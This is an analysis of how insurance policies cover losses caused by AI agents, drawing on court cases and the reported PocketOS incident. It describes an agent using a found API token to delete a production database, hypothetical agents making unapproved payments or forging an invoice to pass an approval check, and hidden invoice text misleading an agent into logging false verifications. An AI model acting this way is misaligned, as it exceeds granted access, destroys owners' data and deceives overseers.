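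| Data input by an authorised natural person (*Aqua Star*) | Excluded, unless the court treats the entry as an instruction | Probably not excluded, unless a person fed the invoice to the agent |

These are estimates, and a policy may contain several of the clauses. If the exclusion for data entry does not apply, a business could still lose its claim because the invoice came by email.

### An agent that nobody deceived

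Most of these exclusions do not apply to claim C, which involves no outsider. If the agent pays suppliers twice, nobody has induced the payments by a trick or emailed a fraudulent instruction. The exclusion in *Aqua Star* does not apply either, because the agent is not a natural person. But this helps the business little, because these exclusions limit cover for fraud, and proving that the business never consented to a duplicate payment does not prove that anyone defrauded it.

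The argument about advance consent is also different here. A business that tells an agent to pay each invoice once has not agreed to pay twice. But if it tells an agent to delete old files and gives the agent access to everything, it may have permitted more than it meant to.

More surprisingly, HSB's wording could cover a loss caused by the business's own AI agent. As Simpson Thacher quotes it, the definition of computer crimes covered "intentional, fraudulent or unauthorized" input, destruction or modification of data, so the act did not have to be fraudulent. It did have to come from an entity other than the insured organisation or a person other than an insured person. If the agent destroys data that costs $600,000 to rebuild, the destruction may well be unauthorised, and the business could argue that the agent is a separate "entity".

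The argument would probably fail. An agent is more naturally seen as the company's tool than as an outside entity, and *Moffatt* shows that a tribunal may reject a company's attempt to disown its software. Making the argument publicly would also be risky, because a customer suing over the agent's mistakes could quote it as evidence that the company did not consider itself in control.

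## Who can be tricked and who can steal: employees and natural persons

Two kinds of crime cover depend on who acted. Social engineering cover pays when an impostor misleads someone at the business into sending money, and employee theft cover pays when someone at the business steals. Many policies require the person who is misled or who steals to be an employee, and define an employee as a natural person. Some also require the impostor to be a natural person. If an AI agent pays a false invoice, or sends money to an account of its own choosing, the loss may therefore fall outside both covers. Depending on the rest of the policy, a loss that doesn't count as social engineering may still qualify for the larger computer fraud cover.

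### A $593,555 loss and two limits

In March 2021 a fraudster emailed the purchasing manager of SJ Computers false invoices that appeared to come from ERI Direct, one of its computer equipment suppliers, but gave a new bank account. The fraudster then broke into the manager's email account and used it to forward the invoices to the chief executive, who rang ERI Direct about the new account and left a voicemail. Nobody rang back before the payment deadline on the invoices, so the chief executive wired $593,555.

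SJ Computers had crime insurance from Travelers, with a limit of $100,000 for social engineering fraud and $1 million for computer fraud. The company first claimed under the social engineering cover, then noticed the higher limit and changed its claim. Travelers accepted the claim only under the social engineering cover, and SJ Computers sued for roughly another $500,000.

In *SJ Computers, LLC v. Travelers Casualty and Surety Company of America* (2022), Chief Judge Schiltz of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed the suit. The policy defined social engineering fraud as the deliberate deception of an employee or authorised person by "a natural person" who used a communication to pose as a vendor, client, employee or authorised person. The facts met every part of this definition. The deceived chief executive was an employee, and the fraudster had posed as both a vendor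 and the purchasing manager. Under the policy, a social engineering fraud loss could not also be a computer fraud loss.

Other provisions would have defeated the claim anyway. The definition of computer fraud excluded any data entry by an employee or authorised person relying on a fraudulent instruction. Exclusion H, which did not apply to the social engineering cover, barred cover for losses from fraudulent documents or instructions "used as source documentation" to enter data or send instructions. The company argued that the break-in to the manager's email account was itself computer fraud. Schiltz replied that the break-in alone had cost the company nothing, and that the loss came from the chief executive's payments.

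He distinguished the appellate decisions for American Tooling and for Ernst & Haas, in which a tricked employee's payment was a direct loss, because neither had analysed a policy with both covers. (He said the same of Mississippi Silicon's case, where the policy did have both, but the insurer won.) Those decisions may therefore help a business that has bought social engineering cover less than they seem to.

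### Strict readings in 2026

Courts have been just as literal about whom the impostor must impersonate. In May 2024 a man calling himself David Casteel contacted a Mississippi law firm, Gore, Kilpatrick & Dambrino, and asked it to collect a $158,850 debt for a company called Brooks Machinery. He signed a fee agreement on June 3, and two days later a cheque arrived, supposedly from the debtor. The firm deposited it, kept $425 as its fee and wired $158,425 to the client. The cheque then bounced. The debt was invented, and the real David Casteel had never had any contact with the firm.

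The firm's cyber policy covered an employee's good faith reliance on an impostor's emailed instruction if the impostor posed as another employee, or as someone who exchanged goods or services with the firm or was under contract to do so. In *Gore, Kilpatrick & Dambrino, PLLC v. Spinnaker Insurance Company* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi held that the real Casteel was not a client, so the fraudster had not posed as one. If the fraudster was himself the client because he had signed the fee agreement, he was not an impostor.

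Lawyers at Bradley Arant reasonably disagree with this reading in National Law Review's *Mississippi Federal Court Finds Social Engineering Endorsement Required Pre-Existing Business Relationship* (2026), since an email can purport to come from a client even if the relationship is invented. But the judge found the clause unambiguous, and the Eleventh Circuit has been similarly strict. It ruled that a mortgage lender was not a title company's client or vendor merely because the two shared a client, according to Carlton Fields' *No Coverage Under Cybercrime Endorsement for Florida Fraudulent Wire Transfer*.

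This matters for a business whose agent adds new suppliers without review. If a fraudster invents a supplier instead of impersonating a real one, wording like Gore's may not cover the loss. The reasoning in Apache's case favours the business, because Apache would have had a better claim if it had owed nobody the money. Neither problem arises if the fraudster sends an invented invoice in a real supplier's name.

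Blue Compass, the recreational vehicle dealer that lost in the Fifth Circuit in June 2026, had paid a $1,251,068.34 construction bill into a fraudster's account. Its policy had a $100,000 limit for "deception fraud" and limits of $2 million for computer fraud and some other crimes, but an exclusion removed deception fraud from the larger covers. Blue Compass therefore argued that the fraud against it was not deception fraud as the policy defined it. The definition required the fraudster to pose as an employee, an owner or a listed business relation, such as a vendor of "goods or services". Blue Compass argued that its builder was not selling services because the result was a building, a tangible thing.

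In *Blue Compass RV, L.L.C. v. Twin City Fire Insurance Company* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit conceded that some dictionary definitions supported the insured's narrow reading of "services", but held that the word's ordinary meaning was clear and included construction work. The opinion is unpublished, but it should worry a business that hopes to argue that "employee" is ambiguous when software does an employee's job. Gore also lost, despite needing a wide definition rather than a narrow one.

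The third dispute was about how many losses a business had suffered. In December 2023 a fraudster posing as a steel supplier persuaded the office manager of Perry & Perry, a building company, to pay two outstanding invoices into a new account. She made the two transfers 97 seconds apart, according to the times in Cowbell Cyber and Obsidian Specialty Insurance Company's *Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). Perry & Perry lost $874,863.70. Its insurer paid $250,000, the limit for cyber crime, and Perry & Perry claimed another $250,000 for the second transfer.

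In *Perry & Perry Builders, Inc. v. Cowbell Cyber, Inc* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas refused the company a second payment. The judge doubted that the number of losses could depend on the company's "own bookkeeping choices". An endorsement also capped payment at $250,000 however many incidents occurred, and he read this as a cap on all of the company's cyber crime losses in the policy period. National Law Review's *Texas Federal Court Reinforces Single Limit for Social Engineering Loss* (2026) points out that even a second payment would have left more than $370,000 uninsured.

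A limit like this is a bigger problem for a business that uses agents. Chubb lists scale as one way AI changes losses, because a compromised system may repeat one mistake across hundreds or thousands of transactions. If an agent takes false bank details from one invoice and uses them for fifty payments overnight, one limit applies to all fifty.

### Can an agent be the misled employee?

SJ Computers' policy defined "Employee" to include "any natural person" whom the company paid and had the right to direct and control. A company has the right to direct its AI agent, but it pays the agent's supplier, not the agent, and software is not a natural person. "Authorized Person" doesn't obviously cover an AI agent either, since the term still requires a person.

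Perry & Perry's policy is no better for the insured. As Cowbell Cyber and Obsidian Specialty Insurance Company quote it, the fraudster must deceive a director, officer, owner, manager or employee with authority to request or make payments. Employees include seasonal workers, independent contractors and volunteers. The list does not mention software, and a court would probably treat such a thorough list as complete. Gore's policy required reliance by "the Named Insured's employee".

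A standard form is more promising. The Insurance Services Office (ISO) drafts model policies that many American insurers adopt. PropertyCasualty360's *Fraudulent Impersonation* (2015) reproduces ISO's social engineering endorsement, which pays for loss from "your having, in good faith, transferred" money in reliance on a false instruction. The instruction must purport to come from a customer, a vendor or someone within the business, and it can arrive in any form. The insuring clause does not expressly require an employee to be the one who relies on the instruction. Verisk's *Clever Criminals and the Evolving ISO Crime & Fidelity Program* explains that a 2022 revision moved this cover into the base crime forms and extended it to false changes of a supplier's bank details.

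In ISO's crime forms, "you" means the insured organisation. A company that pays its bills through software has transferred the money itself, and it acted in good faith if it meant to pay a real supplier. A court that applies the words as strictly as courts did in the 2026 decisions should not add "employee" to a clause that uses "your", even if the insurer argues that everyone understands this cover to be about deceived employees, as PropertyCasualty360 describes it.

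If the agent isn't an employee, a business with Blue Compass's policy could recover much more. That policy defined deception fraud as the misleading of "a person". If hidden text misled only an agent, the business can argue that no person was misled, so the exclusion that defeated Blue Compass's claim does not apply. The computer fraud cover would then pay $550,000 of claim B's $600,000 loss, after a $50,000 retention, provided that the business met the cover's other conditions. The insurer would argue that the agent counts as a person, or that the company is a legal person and was itself misled. If either argument succeeded, the insurer would owe only $100,000.

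Under SJ Computers' policy, the same business would recover $100,000 on claim A but quite possibly nothing on claim B. The social engineering cover would not apply to claim B, because no employee or authorised person was misled. For the same reason, the rule that excludes an employee's entries from computer fraud would not apply either. But Exclusion H could still apply, because it does not mention employees. An invoice with a fraudster's bank details is a fraudulent document, and the agent used it to send instructions to the bank. The business could argue that a hidden command works as code and not as source documentation. That argument is reasonable for white text on a white page, but weak for an ordinary forgery.

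This changes if a finance manager approves the agent's payments, because the fraudster then has an employee to mislead. Even if the manager saw only the agent's summary, the false details in it came from the fraudster. The approval could gain the business $100,000 under SJ Computers' policy but cost it $450,000 under Blue Compass's.

### Can an AI system be the impostor?

SJ Computers' policy required "a natural person" to do the impersonating as well. Schiltz treated this requirement as met even though the fraudster was still unidentified when he ruled. In 2022 it was safe to assume that a human had written the emails. He also remarked that the complaint did not state that the purchasing manager was a natural person, but that a court may use some common sense.

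That assumption is weaker now. In *AI-driven fraud and corporate crime* (February 2026), Dana Wells, a specialist at the insurance broker WTW, advises businesses to confirm that their cover does not require the fraudulent instruction to come from a natural person. She reports that crime insurers suggest a criminal's use of AI will not affect an otherwise valid claim. She thinks wording without the requirement better matches what the market generally understands the cover to be for.

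A deepfake should cause little difficulty. Someone who uses software to imitate a chief executive's face on a video call is impersonating the chief executive, just as if they had worn a disguise. Automated fraud is harder to classify. Suppose a criminal tells an AI agent to find companies with weak payment controls and collect what it can. The agent chooses the victim, works out who supplies it, then writes emails and answers questions while posing as that supplier. The criminal intended fraud but may never have heard of the supplier, so an insurer could plausibly deny that the criminal impersonated it.

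I expect most judges to reject that defence, since a person who sets a machine to defraud strangers is responsible for the false statements it sends them. But the business still has the burden of proof, and fraudsters are rarely caught. If the insurer wins, the $1 million computer fraud cover does not apply either, because an employee relied on a false instruction and because Exclusion H excludes the loss.

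Other policies avoid the dispute with broader words such as "imposter", "someone" or "unauthorized third party". Even this wording would not help if no human meant to defraud anyone. If a real supplier's AI agent malfunctions and bills for goods that nobody ordered, there is no impostor, because the invoice comes from the supplier. The business would have to ask the supplier for its money back.

| Policy | Whom the fraudster must mislead | Who must do the misleading | Does the cover suit claim B? |
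|---|---|---|---|
| SJ Computers | An employee or authorised person | A natural person | Probably not |
| Perry & Perry | A listed officer, owner or worker with power over payments | An unauthorised third party | Probably not |
| Gore | The insured, through an employee who relies on an email | An impostor | Probably not |
| Blue Compass | "A person" | "Someone" other than an identified employee | Leans against, unless the company is the person |
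| ISO endorsement | "You", the insured organisation | An impostor | Leans towards, if the business verified the instruction |

### Call-backs that an agent can make

Many insurers will pay a social engineering claim only if the business first checked the instruction, usually by calling a number it already had. Lowenstein Sandler's *Call Me Maybe* adds that some policies require a different channel from the one that carried the request, so replying to an emailed request would not count. The ISO endorsement lets the business choose to verify every instruction, only those above a set amount, or none. If it chooses to verify, doing so is a "precondition to coverage".

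An incomplete check is unlikely to be enough. SJ Computers' chief executive called the right company but paid without getting an answer. According to the Property Insurance Coverage Law Blog, Perry & Perry's office manager also called, but used a number from the fraudster's message. Both insurers still accepted social engineering claims, but an insurer with a strict call-back clause could have refused them.

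The wording again determines whether software can do the verification. The ISO endorsement requires "you" to verify instructions by a pre-arranged call-back "or other established verification procedure". A company could meet this with a system that holds any payment to a new account until the supplier confirms the change through a separate channel. Intact Insurance's *Social Engineering Endorsement* (2020) is stricter, requiring that "an Employee verified" the instruction and that the business document the check and submit the evidence with its claim. If "Employee" means a natural person, the business would have no cover even if an agent made the call perfectly. A member of staff would have to verify each instruction, which removes much of the reason for using an agent.

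An agent can easily keep the records that such clauses require, but the records may be wrong. Hidden text in an invoice could supply a false telephone number, or state that the finance team has already confirmed the account. The agent might then log the payment as verified, which would not satisfy a condition that somebody actually carry out the check. A safer design gives the check to separate software that never reads the invoice, takes the telephone number from the supplier's existing file and can block the payment.

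*Social Engineering Fraud and Your Crime Policy*, by the law firm Ward and Smith, mentions endorsements that require two people to authorise large transfers. Two copies of the same agent would be a poor substitute for two people, since text that deceives one copy will probably deceive the other. Chubb suggests asking insurers whether they will treat controls like these as warranties, which are promises the business must keep or risk losing its cover. A business that automates its payments should also ask whether a person has to carry out these controls or whether software can.

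### Can an agent be the thief?

Employee theft cover is often the most generous part of a crime policy. Allmerica Financial Benefits Insurance Company's *Government Crime Policy Declarations*, for the town of Canton, Connecticut, set a limit of $500,000 for employee theft and only $100,000 for computer and funds transfer fraud. The ISO theft clause covers theft by an employee "whether identified or not", acting alone or with others. Financial institution bonds have traditionally also required a "manifest intent" to cause the insured a loss and to obtain a benefit for the employee or someone else.

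An agent fails the first requirement if "employee" means a natural person. Wells warns that it may become unclear whether theft cover is available as AI takes over jobs that employees used to do. The Star quotes Phil Dawson of Armilla, an insurer that specialises in AI, on a commercial real estate firm that wanted to cover its AI agent as a regular employee but had to take a special policy instead.

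Giving an AI agent a job title will not change the result. Armilla's *AI Just Became Labor. Your Insurance Still Thinks It's Software* (2026) describes a company that put an agent on its organisation chart as a "Senior Associate", with its own inbox and performance targets. Armilla sells insurance for this kind of risk, so it has an interest in making the coverage gap look wide. But the policy wording supports it on this point, because software with a job title is still not a natural person.

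Now suppose that in claim C the agent itself chooses where to send the $600,000. Its task was to finish a large data project on time, and it paid a computing company in advance for capacity that nobody had approved. No outsider deceived it and no employee gained anything. The spending was unauthorised, but it is hard to call it theft, which ordinarily requires a dishonest taking. Chubb asks whether a similar case, in which a finance tool pays the wrong beneficiary, is fraud or error, and notes that many crime policies do not cover pure error.

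The business has a better argument if the agent lied, for example by creating a false invoice to get the payment past an approval check. Canton's computer fraud clause covers a fraudulent entry of data that causes a transfer of money, and entering a false invoice seems to qualify. The clause excludes entries by "a person or organization with authorized access", but an agent is not a person or an organization.

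It is hard to say whose fraud it was, because fraud normally involves an intention to deceive. If a court looks for that intention in the people who set up the agent, as the Singapore majority looked to B2C2's programmer, it will find none. If it attributes the agent's conduct to the company, the business faces an exclusion for dishonest acts "committed by you". The policy also excludes dishonest acts by the insured's "authorized representatives", a phrase that fits an agent with the company's bank credentials fairly well. The business would have to persuade a court that its software could be dishonest but did not represent the business, and an insurer should usually win that argument.

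If an employee instead told the agent to send the money, the employee is a thief who used a tool, and with Canton's limits the insurer would pay $500,000 of the $600,000. The business does not have to identify the employee, but it must still show that one was responsible. Before companies used agents, a missing sum and a valid internal login were strong evidence that an employee was responsible. Now the agent may have acted alone, so whether the theft cover pays anything could depend on the record of who gave the agent which instructions.

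## Losses with no outsider: agents that exceed their instructions

Crime insurance is of little use in claim C, so a business whose own agent destroys its data will probably claim on its cyber policy instead. Insurers designed cyber policies mainly for attacks, but many current forms also pay for some accidents. Whether they pay for damage by a misaligned agent depends on what event the form requires and, to a surprising degree, on who owns the computer that held the data.

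### The events that start cover

Insurers call the event that starts cover a trigger. The usual trigger is a security failure, or security breach, in which the company's defences fail to stop something like a hack or a virus. Many policy forms add a wider trigger called system failure, for unplanned outages such as one that follows a botched software update.

Beazley's *Renewal Schedule* (2026), a policy for the British Kendo Association, contains both triggers. It defines a security breach as "a failure of computer security to prevent" certain events, including "Unauthorised Access or Use". That term covers access or use by an unauthorised person and "the use of Computer Systems in an unauthorised manner". A system failure is "an unintentional and unplanned interruption of Computer Systems" that does not result from a security breach.

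The words about an unauthorised manner appear to cover insiders who misuse valid access. Suppose a network administrator, angry about a pay cut, logs in with a valid password and wipes the customer records. The administrator is an authorised person, but few people would call this an authorised way to use the system. The form excludes malicious acts by an insured, a term that can include employees. When applying that exclusion, however, it attributes to the company only the acts and knowledge of its "Control Group", meaning directors, officers and people in similar positions. Neither the administrator nor an AI agent is in that group, so the company could still claim for what the administrator did.

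Infosecurity Magazine's view of cyber wording is too pessimistic for this form. The magazine argues that such wording is written for losses caused by an intruder, so a company whose own agent deletes records with valid credentials may have nothing to trigger cover. The Oregon State Bar Professional Liability Fund's *Cyber Liability & Breach Response Endorsement* (2026), which covers law firms, uses the same definition of unauthorised access or use.

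Tokio Marine HCC's *CyberGuard Plus Policy* (2026) divides outages into malicious and operational. An operational system failure is an unplanned outage, interruption or degradation of service, "including, but not limited to" one caused by an administrative or programming error. Because that list is open-ended, a business may not need to show what sort of error its agent made.

The losses a policy covers can depend on the trigger. Beazley's form covers lost income after either a security breach or a system failure, but covers data restoration only after a security breach. Tokio Marine HCC covers data restoration after either, and a form from Qdos, another British provider, also covers data recovery after a system failure. The Oregon endorsement has no system failure trigger, so a law firm whose agent wipes its case files must prove a security breach to recover for lost income or data.

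### PocketOS and its deleted database

PocketOS provides software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking. The AI Incident Database dates the deletion of PocketOS's data to April 24, 2026. A coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a separate system for testing changes.

The agent ran into a credential mismatch, according to VPN Central's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds*. It then found an API token, which works like a password for software, in an unrelated file. The token was for PocketOS's account with Railway, the company that hosted its data, and allowed far more than the testing task required. The agent used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database.

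In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote that a single command to Railway had removed both the database and its volume-level backups. When asked to explain itself, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the most recent surviving copy was three months old. *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that the disruption lasted more than 30 hours and nearly halted some customers' businesses. PocketOS eventually recovered the data with Railway's help.

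On these facts, the agent had authorised access to the staging environment. Its access to the live data is harder to classify, because Railway's system accepted the token but nobody had given it to the agent. The deletion was not an authorised act, since nobody asked for it and the agent's rules apparently forbade it. PocketOS did not give informed consent either, because it didn't know what the agent was about to do.

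Under Beazley's wording, this looks like a use of computers in an unauthorised manner. An insurer could argue that computer security did not fail, because Railway's computers correctly accepted a valid token. That argument is weak because the definition expressly includes access resulting from the theft of a password, and a system that admits a thief with a stolen password is also working as designed.

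The insurer has a better objection, whether or not the agent had authority, because Railway operated the computers that held PocketOS's database. Under Beazley's form, for the insured's own losses, the insured's computer system includes only computers that the insured operates and either owns or leases. A Beazley guide confirms that data recovery costs do not include restoring data outside that system. PocketOS would therefore probably recover nothing under this form for restoring the data, even if a court agreed that the agent had caused a security breach.

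PocketOS could still claim lost income under the cover for interruptions at a supplier. The kendo association's policy limits that cover to £100,000, compared with £500,000 for interruptions of the policyholder's own systems, and excludes the first eight hours. The insurer might also argue that Railway's systems were not interrupted, because they kept running and only one customer lost a volume.

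Tokio Marine HCC's form is less restrictive about where data is held, because its definition of data assets includes data that a service provider holds. But if the outage is at the provider, the form covers only listed causes, one of which is a mistake by the provider in running its systems. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reports that Crane blamed Railway as well as the agent. The deletion itself was not Railway's mistake, but a design that let one command destroy the backups might count as an operational mistake.

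Another accepted cause is "unauthorised access to, or unauthorised use of," the provider's system. The clause does not specify whose permission matters. Railway accepted commands from anyone with a valid token, but PocketOS had not allowed its agent to use the token in question. PocketOS can reasonably argue that its own permission should count, because it is the insured and owned the data. If it had kept the database on its own server, it could have claimed under the open-ended operational trigger without having to settle whose permission matters.

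The order of events is also a problem, because Tokio Marine HCC pays to restore data if a system failure caused the damage, but at PocketOS the deletion caused the outage. The business would answer that losing the database was a system failure. That seems the better reading, since otherwise the cover would not apply to many accidental deletions. A business would have a harder case if an agent erased an old archive without causing an outage.

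PocketOS might find it easier to insure against its customers' claims than against its own losses. Beazley's liability cover applies to systems that a contractor hosts, and its definition of a data breach includes the "loss" of personal information or of another company's records. If a rental company sued over missing customer records, PocketOS might not have to prove that anyone's access was unauthorised.

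### Borrowing from the law on hacking

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. Because cyber policies use similar language, either side in an insurance dispute might cite decisions on the Act.

The leading case is *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, used his valid login to look up a licence plate for money. The US Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use that database, even though his purpose broke police rules. The Court compared access to a gate that is either up or down. It left open whether only technical barriers count as gates, or also limits in contracts and policies. Justice Thomas dissented, pointing out that a valet who may park a car may not take it for a joyride.

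On this test, an agent whose login allows it to delete files probably has authorised access even when it deletes the wrong ones. PocketOS's agent is a harder case. The token let it in, but that alone doesn't make the access authorised, since someone who logs in with a stolen password is still an intruder.

Perplexity's Comet browser includes an AI assistant that can shop on Amazon from a user's account. Amazon sued over it in November 2025 (*Amazon v. Perplexity*) and won a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continued (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026). The trial judge, Maxine Chesney, found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon" (Engadget, *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*).

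The Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on August 4, 2026. It held that the user is the one who accesses Amazon and that the assistant is the user's tool (Ropes & Gray, *Tool or Intruder*, 2026). Amazon was therefore unlikely to win under the federal Act or its Californian counterpart. The court reasoned that the assistant needs direction from the user and instructions from Perplexity's servers, and so "cannot operate wholly independently" (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *9th Circuit reverses injunction*, 2026).

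That ruling was about the injunction and did not finally decide Amazon's claims. *9th Circuit Vacates Injunction In Amazon Suit Against Perplexity* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the judges noted the limits of their holding. Amazon said it remained confident in its case and was considering its next steps, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*.

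An insurer could combine the two decisions against PocketOS. If access through an agent counts as the user's own access, then PocketOS accessed its own Railway account with its own valid token, and the access was authorised. The insurer could add that "unauthorised access" should mean the same thing in a policy as in the law on hacking, because businesses need to know in advance what their policies cover. New York's highest court distinguished hackers from authorised users in much the same way in Universal American's case.

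The case against borrowing these meanings is stronger, at least for the Beazley and Oregon forms. Their definition covers use "in an unauthorised manner", which describes the valet's joyride well. A court that applied *Van Buren* to those words would replace the policy's definition with a statute's.

The reasons for reading the Act narrowly do not apply to insurance either. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court worried that a broad reading would make it a crime for employees to check personal email at work. Reading an insurance policy broadly does not expose employees to prosecution. Courts also tend to resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in favour of the accused, and doubt about a policy in favour of the insured. They may therefore read the same unclear phrase narrowly in a prosecution and broadly in a coverage dispute.

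*Amazon v. Perplexity* helps the insurer even less. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning relied on the assistant acting on its user's directions, but nobody at PocketOS directed the agent to delete anything. The two decisions are American, whereas Beazley's and Tokio Marine HCC's forms are British. The decisions would be more useful to an insurer in an American dispute over a policy that requires "unauthorized access" and does not mention unauthorised use.

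### What insurers and lawyers said in 2026

In August 2026, Reuters interviewed eight executives and analysts about AI agents and cyber cover. Its article, carried by Claims Journal, reported that Beazley, QBE and MSIG were reviewing their policies, and that most insurers were clarifying how existing wording applied to AI instead of excluding it. MSIG's Ryan Kratz said that insurers would have to keep reviewing policy language as AI becomes able to carry out attacks on its own. Serene Davis, QBE's global head of cyber, said that cyber policies would still cover the losses if an AI-related event led to a conventional cyber incident.

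It is unclear whether PocketOS's loss would pass Davis's test, because the outage was conventional but its cause was not. Karthik Ramakrishnan, the chief executive of Armilla, told Reuters that the harder cases have no conventional attacker and possibly no unauthorised use of credentials. PocketOS's case is not among the hardest by that standard, because the agent used a token nobody had given it.

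Reuters also reported that some insurers may treat a costly decision by an agent "acting as designed" as a non-cyber event. Similarly, Morgan Lewis expects cyber policies to cover losses when an agent causes a recognised event such as a network interruption, but perhaps not when it "simply makes a poor decision within the authority it was granted". The firm thinks a loss from such a decision may look more like an operational or professional liability.

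That might leave the business with no cover, since professional liability insurance would pay only if a client made a claim. The triggers in the current forms also lack the distinction. Under Beazley's wording, an unintentional and unplanned interruption is a system failure whether or not the agent worked as its developer intended. Insurers that want to exclude bad decisions by agents will have to add an express exclusion.

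Beazley announced a "clarifying endorsement" on AI for its cyber policy in September, according to Insurance Age's *Beazley addresses rise in AI-related cyber threats with new endorsement* (2026). The endorsement expressly addresses AI-related events within existing cover. It may reassure a business that fears an AI-assisted attack, but it does not obviously entitle that business to data recovery costs after a system failure that involved no attack.

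According to Morgan Lewis, the Geneva Association, an insurance industry research body, thinks that agents make causation and liability harder to trace, and that a company's ability to get cover may depend on how mature its governance is. In a report on cyber resilience, the Geneva Association (2026) also stresses separated systems and access to backups, which would have made PocketOS's loss much smaller.

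There is still little public discussion of companies that damage their own data. In September the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM named four AI loss scenarios that involve different policies: a deepfake payment fraud, a data breach, a faulty output that harms someone else, and an outage at an AI provider. None involves a company's agent deleting the company's own records. Hinton (2026) notes in *One AI Failure, Four Policies* that their report does not identify which policy pays for each scenario.

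### Three versions of claim C

Suppose the business in claim C keeps its data on its own server and has a cyber policy with a $1 million limit for data recovery and a $25,000 retention. Its agent deletes data that costs $600,000 to rebuild, and the deletion takes the business's main system offline.

Use of computers in an unauthorised manner more plausibly means going beyond a limit on what the user may do than doing anything destructive that nobody wanted. The business may argue for the wider meaning, but it would turn many ordinary accidents into security breaches. Nobody wants a technician to type the wrong command, yet Beazley's form has a separate system failure trigger for unintended outages, and that trigger does not cover data recovery.

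In the mildest version, the agent misreads an instruction. A manager tells it to delete the records of "inactive customers", meaning those who have closed their accounts, and it deletes the records of everyone who has not bought anything for a year. The agent had permission to do the task it was attempting. This is close to an administrator's error, so Beazley's form would probably pay for lost income but nothing towards the $600,000. Tokio Marine HCC's form would probably pay $575,000, if the deletion counts as a system failure.

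The business has a better claim under Beazley's form if the agent breaks a written rule. Suppose the agent's standing instructions forbid it to delete customer data without a manager's approval, but its login allows the deletion and it goes ahead without asking. The business can then point to a specific limit that the agent exceeded. The insurer would reply that a sentence in an agent's instructions is not "computer security", so no security failed. The form does not define that phrase, and the business can answer that having no technical barrier behind an important rule is itself a security failure. The business's argument is slightly better if the rule was definite, but an instruction to "be careful with customer data" would not help it much.

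The claim is strongest when the agent uses a credential it found rather than one it was given, as at PocketOS. It is doubtful whether software can commit theft, but Beazley's definition mentions stolen passwords only as an example of unauthorised access. The insurer could argue that the company allowed the token's use by leaving it where the agent could read it. But someone who carelessly leaves the key to a safe in an unlocked drawer has not given the cleaner permission to open the safe.

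| What the agent does | Access under *Van Buren* | Data recovery, Beazley | Data recovery, Tokio Marine HCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreads an instruction | Authorised | Probably nothing | Probably $575,000 |
| Breaks a written rule | Authorised, if only technical barriers count | Leans towards $575,000 | Probably $575,000 |
| Uses a credential it found | Probably unauthorised | Probably $575,000 | Probably $575,000 |

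These are estimates, and they assume that no exclusion applies. Tokio Marine HCC's form excludes losses that result "solely from routine maintenance", and an insurer might cite this exclusion if the agent was tidying up a database.

Beazley's wording covers a business better when an agent disobeys its instructions than when it misunderstands them. For the same $600,000 loss, the insurer could pay $575,000 or nothing, depending on whether somebody had written down a rule. A business making a claim will therefore want to describe a misunderstanding as disobedience, while its insurer will want to describe disobedience as a misunderstanding.

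The agent's own explanation is poor evidence for either description. A language model asked to explain a mistake can produce a plausible story that does not reflect the actual cause. The agent's confession at PocketOS is useful mainly as a list of rules to compare with the instructions the agent received. The logs that Morgan Lewis recommends are better evidence. Tokio Marine HCC requires "clear evidence" that the trigger directly caused the loss, so a business without these logs could lose even a good claim.

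None of this helps if the agent pays suppliers twice instead of deleting data. Beazley's form excludes the loss or transfer of money except under its electronic crime cover, which the kendo association did not buy. For mistaken payments, that cover requires a fraudulent instruction from a third party, and it excludes accounting errors and product malfunctions. The business would have to ask its suppliers to refund the duplicate payments.

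## Accident and intent when an agent harms others

When an agent deletes its owner's data, the owner bears the loss. If it deletes a supplier's data, the supplier may sue the owner for the $600,000 cost of rebuilding the data, and the owner will claim on its liability insurance. Liability insurance covers accidents but not harm that the insured intended. An agent can appear to have intended the damage, so the owner and its insurer may disagree about whose intention matters.

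### Accidents, expected harm and wilful acts

Insurance covers events that might not happen, a principle called fortuity. Homeowners cannot insure a house that is already burning, or collect on one they deliberately burned down.

General liability policies usually build this principle into the insuring agreement, which covers injury or damage caused by an "occurrence", defined as an accident. Many also exclude harm that is "either expected or intended from the standpoint of the insured", as a policy did in a 1991 California Supreme Court case. Some states bar cover for wilful acts whatever the policy says. Under *Section 533* (2023) of the California Insurance Code, a rule that dates from 1935, an insurer does not have to pay for a loss that the insured caused by a "wilful act", but it remains liable for negligence by the insured or by "the insured's agents or others".

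Carelessness is insurable because the harm it causes is still accidental, as when a driver hits a cyclist while reading a text message. It would not be an accident if the driver had aimed at the cyclist.

### Whose intention counts

In *Arenson v. Nat. Automobile & Cas. Ins. Co* (1955), a school district won a judgment against a father whose son had started a fire that damaged school property. The father's policy, which also insured the boy, excluded damage "caused intentionally by or at the direction of the insured". The California Supreme Court made the insurer pay without deciding whether the boy had acted intentionally. It read the exclusion as preventing people from insuring against their own wrongs, and held that section 533 does not apply to someone who is "not personally at fault".

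The leading modern decision is the California Supreme Court's *Liberty Surplus Ins. Corp. v. Ledesma & Meyer Construction Co., Inc.* (2018). Ledesma & Meyer managed a building project at a middle school. A 13-year-old student alleged that the company's assistant superintendent had sexually abused her, and sued the company for negligently hiring, keeping and supervising him. A federal trial judge found no accident, because the company had hired the man on purpose and the hiring was too remote from the abuse.

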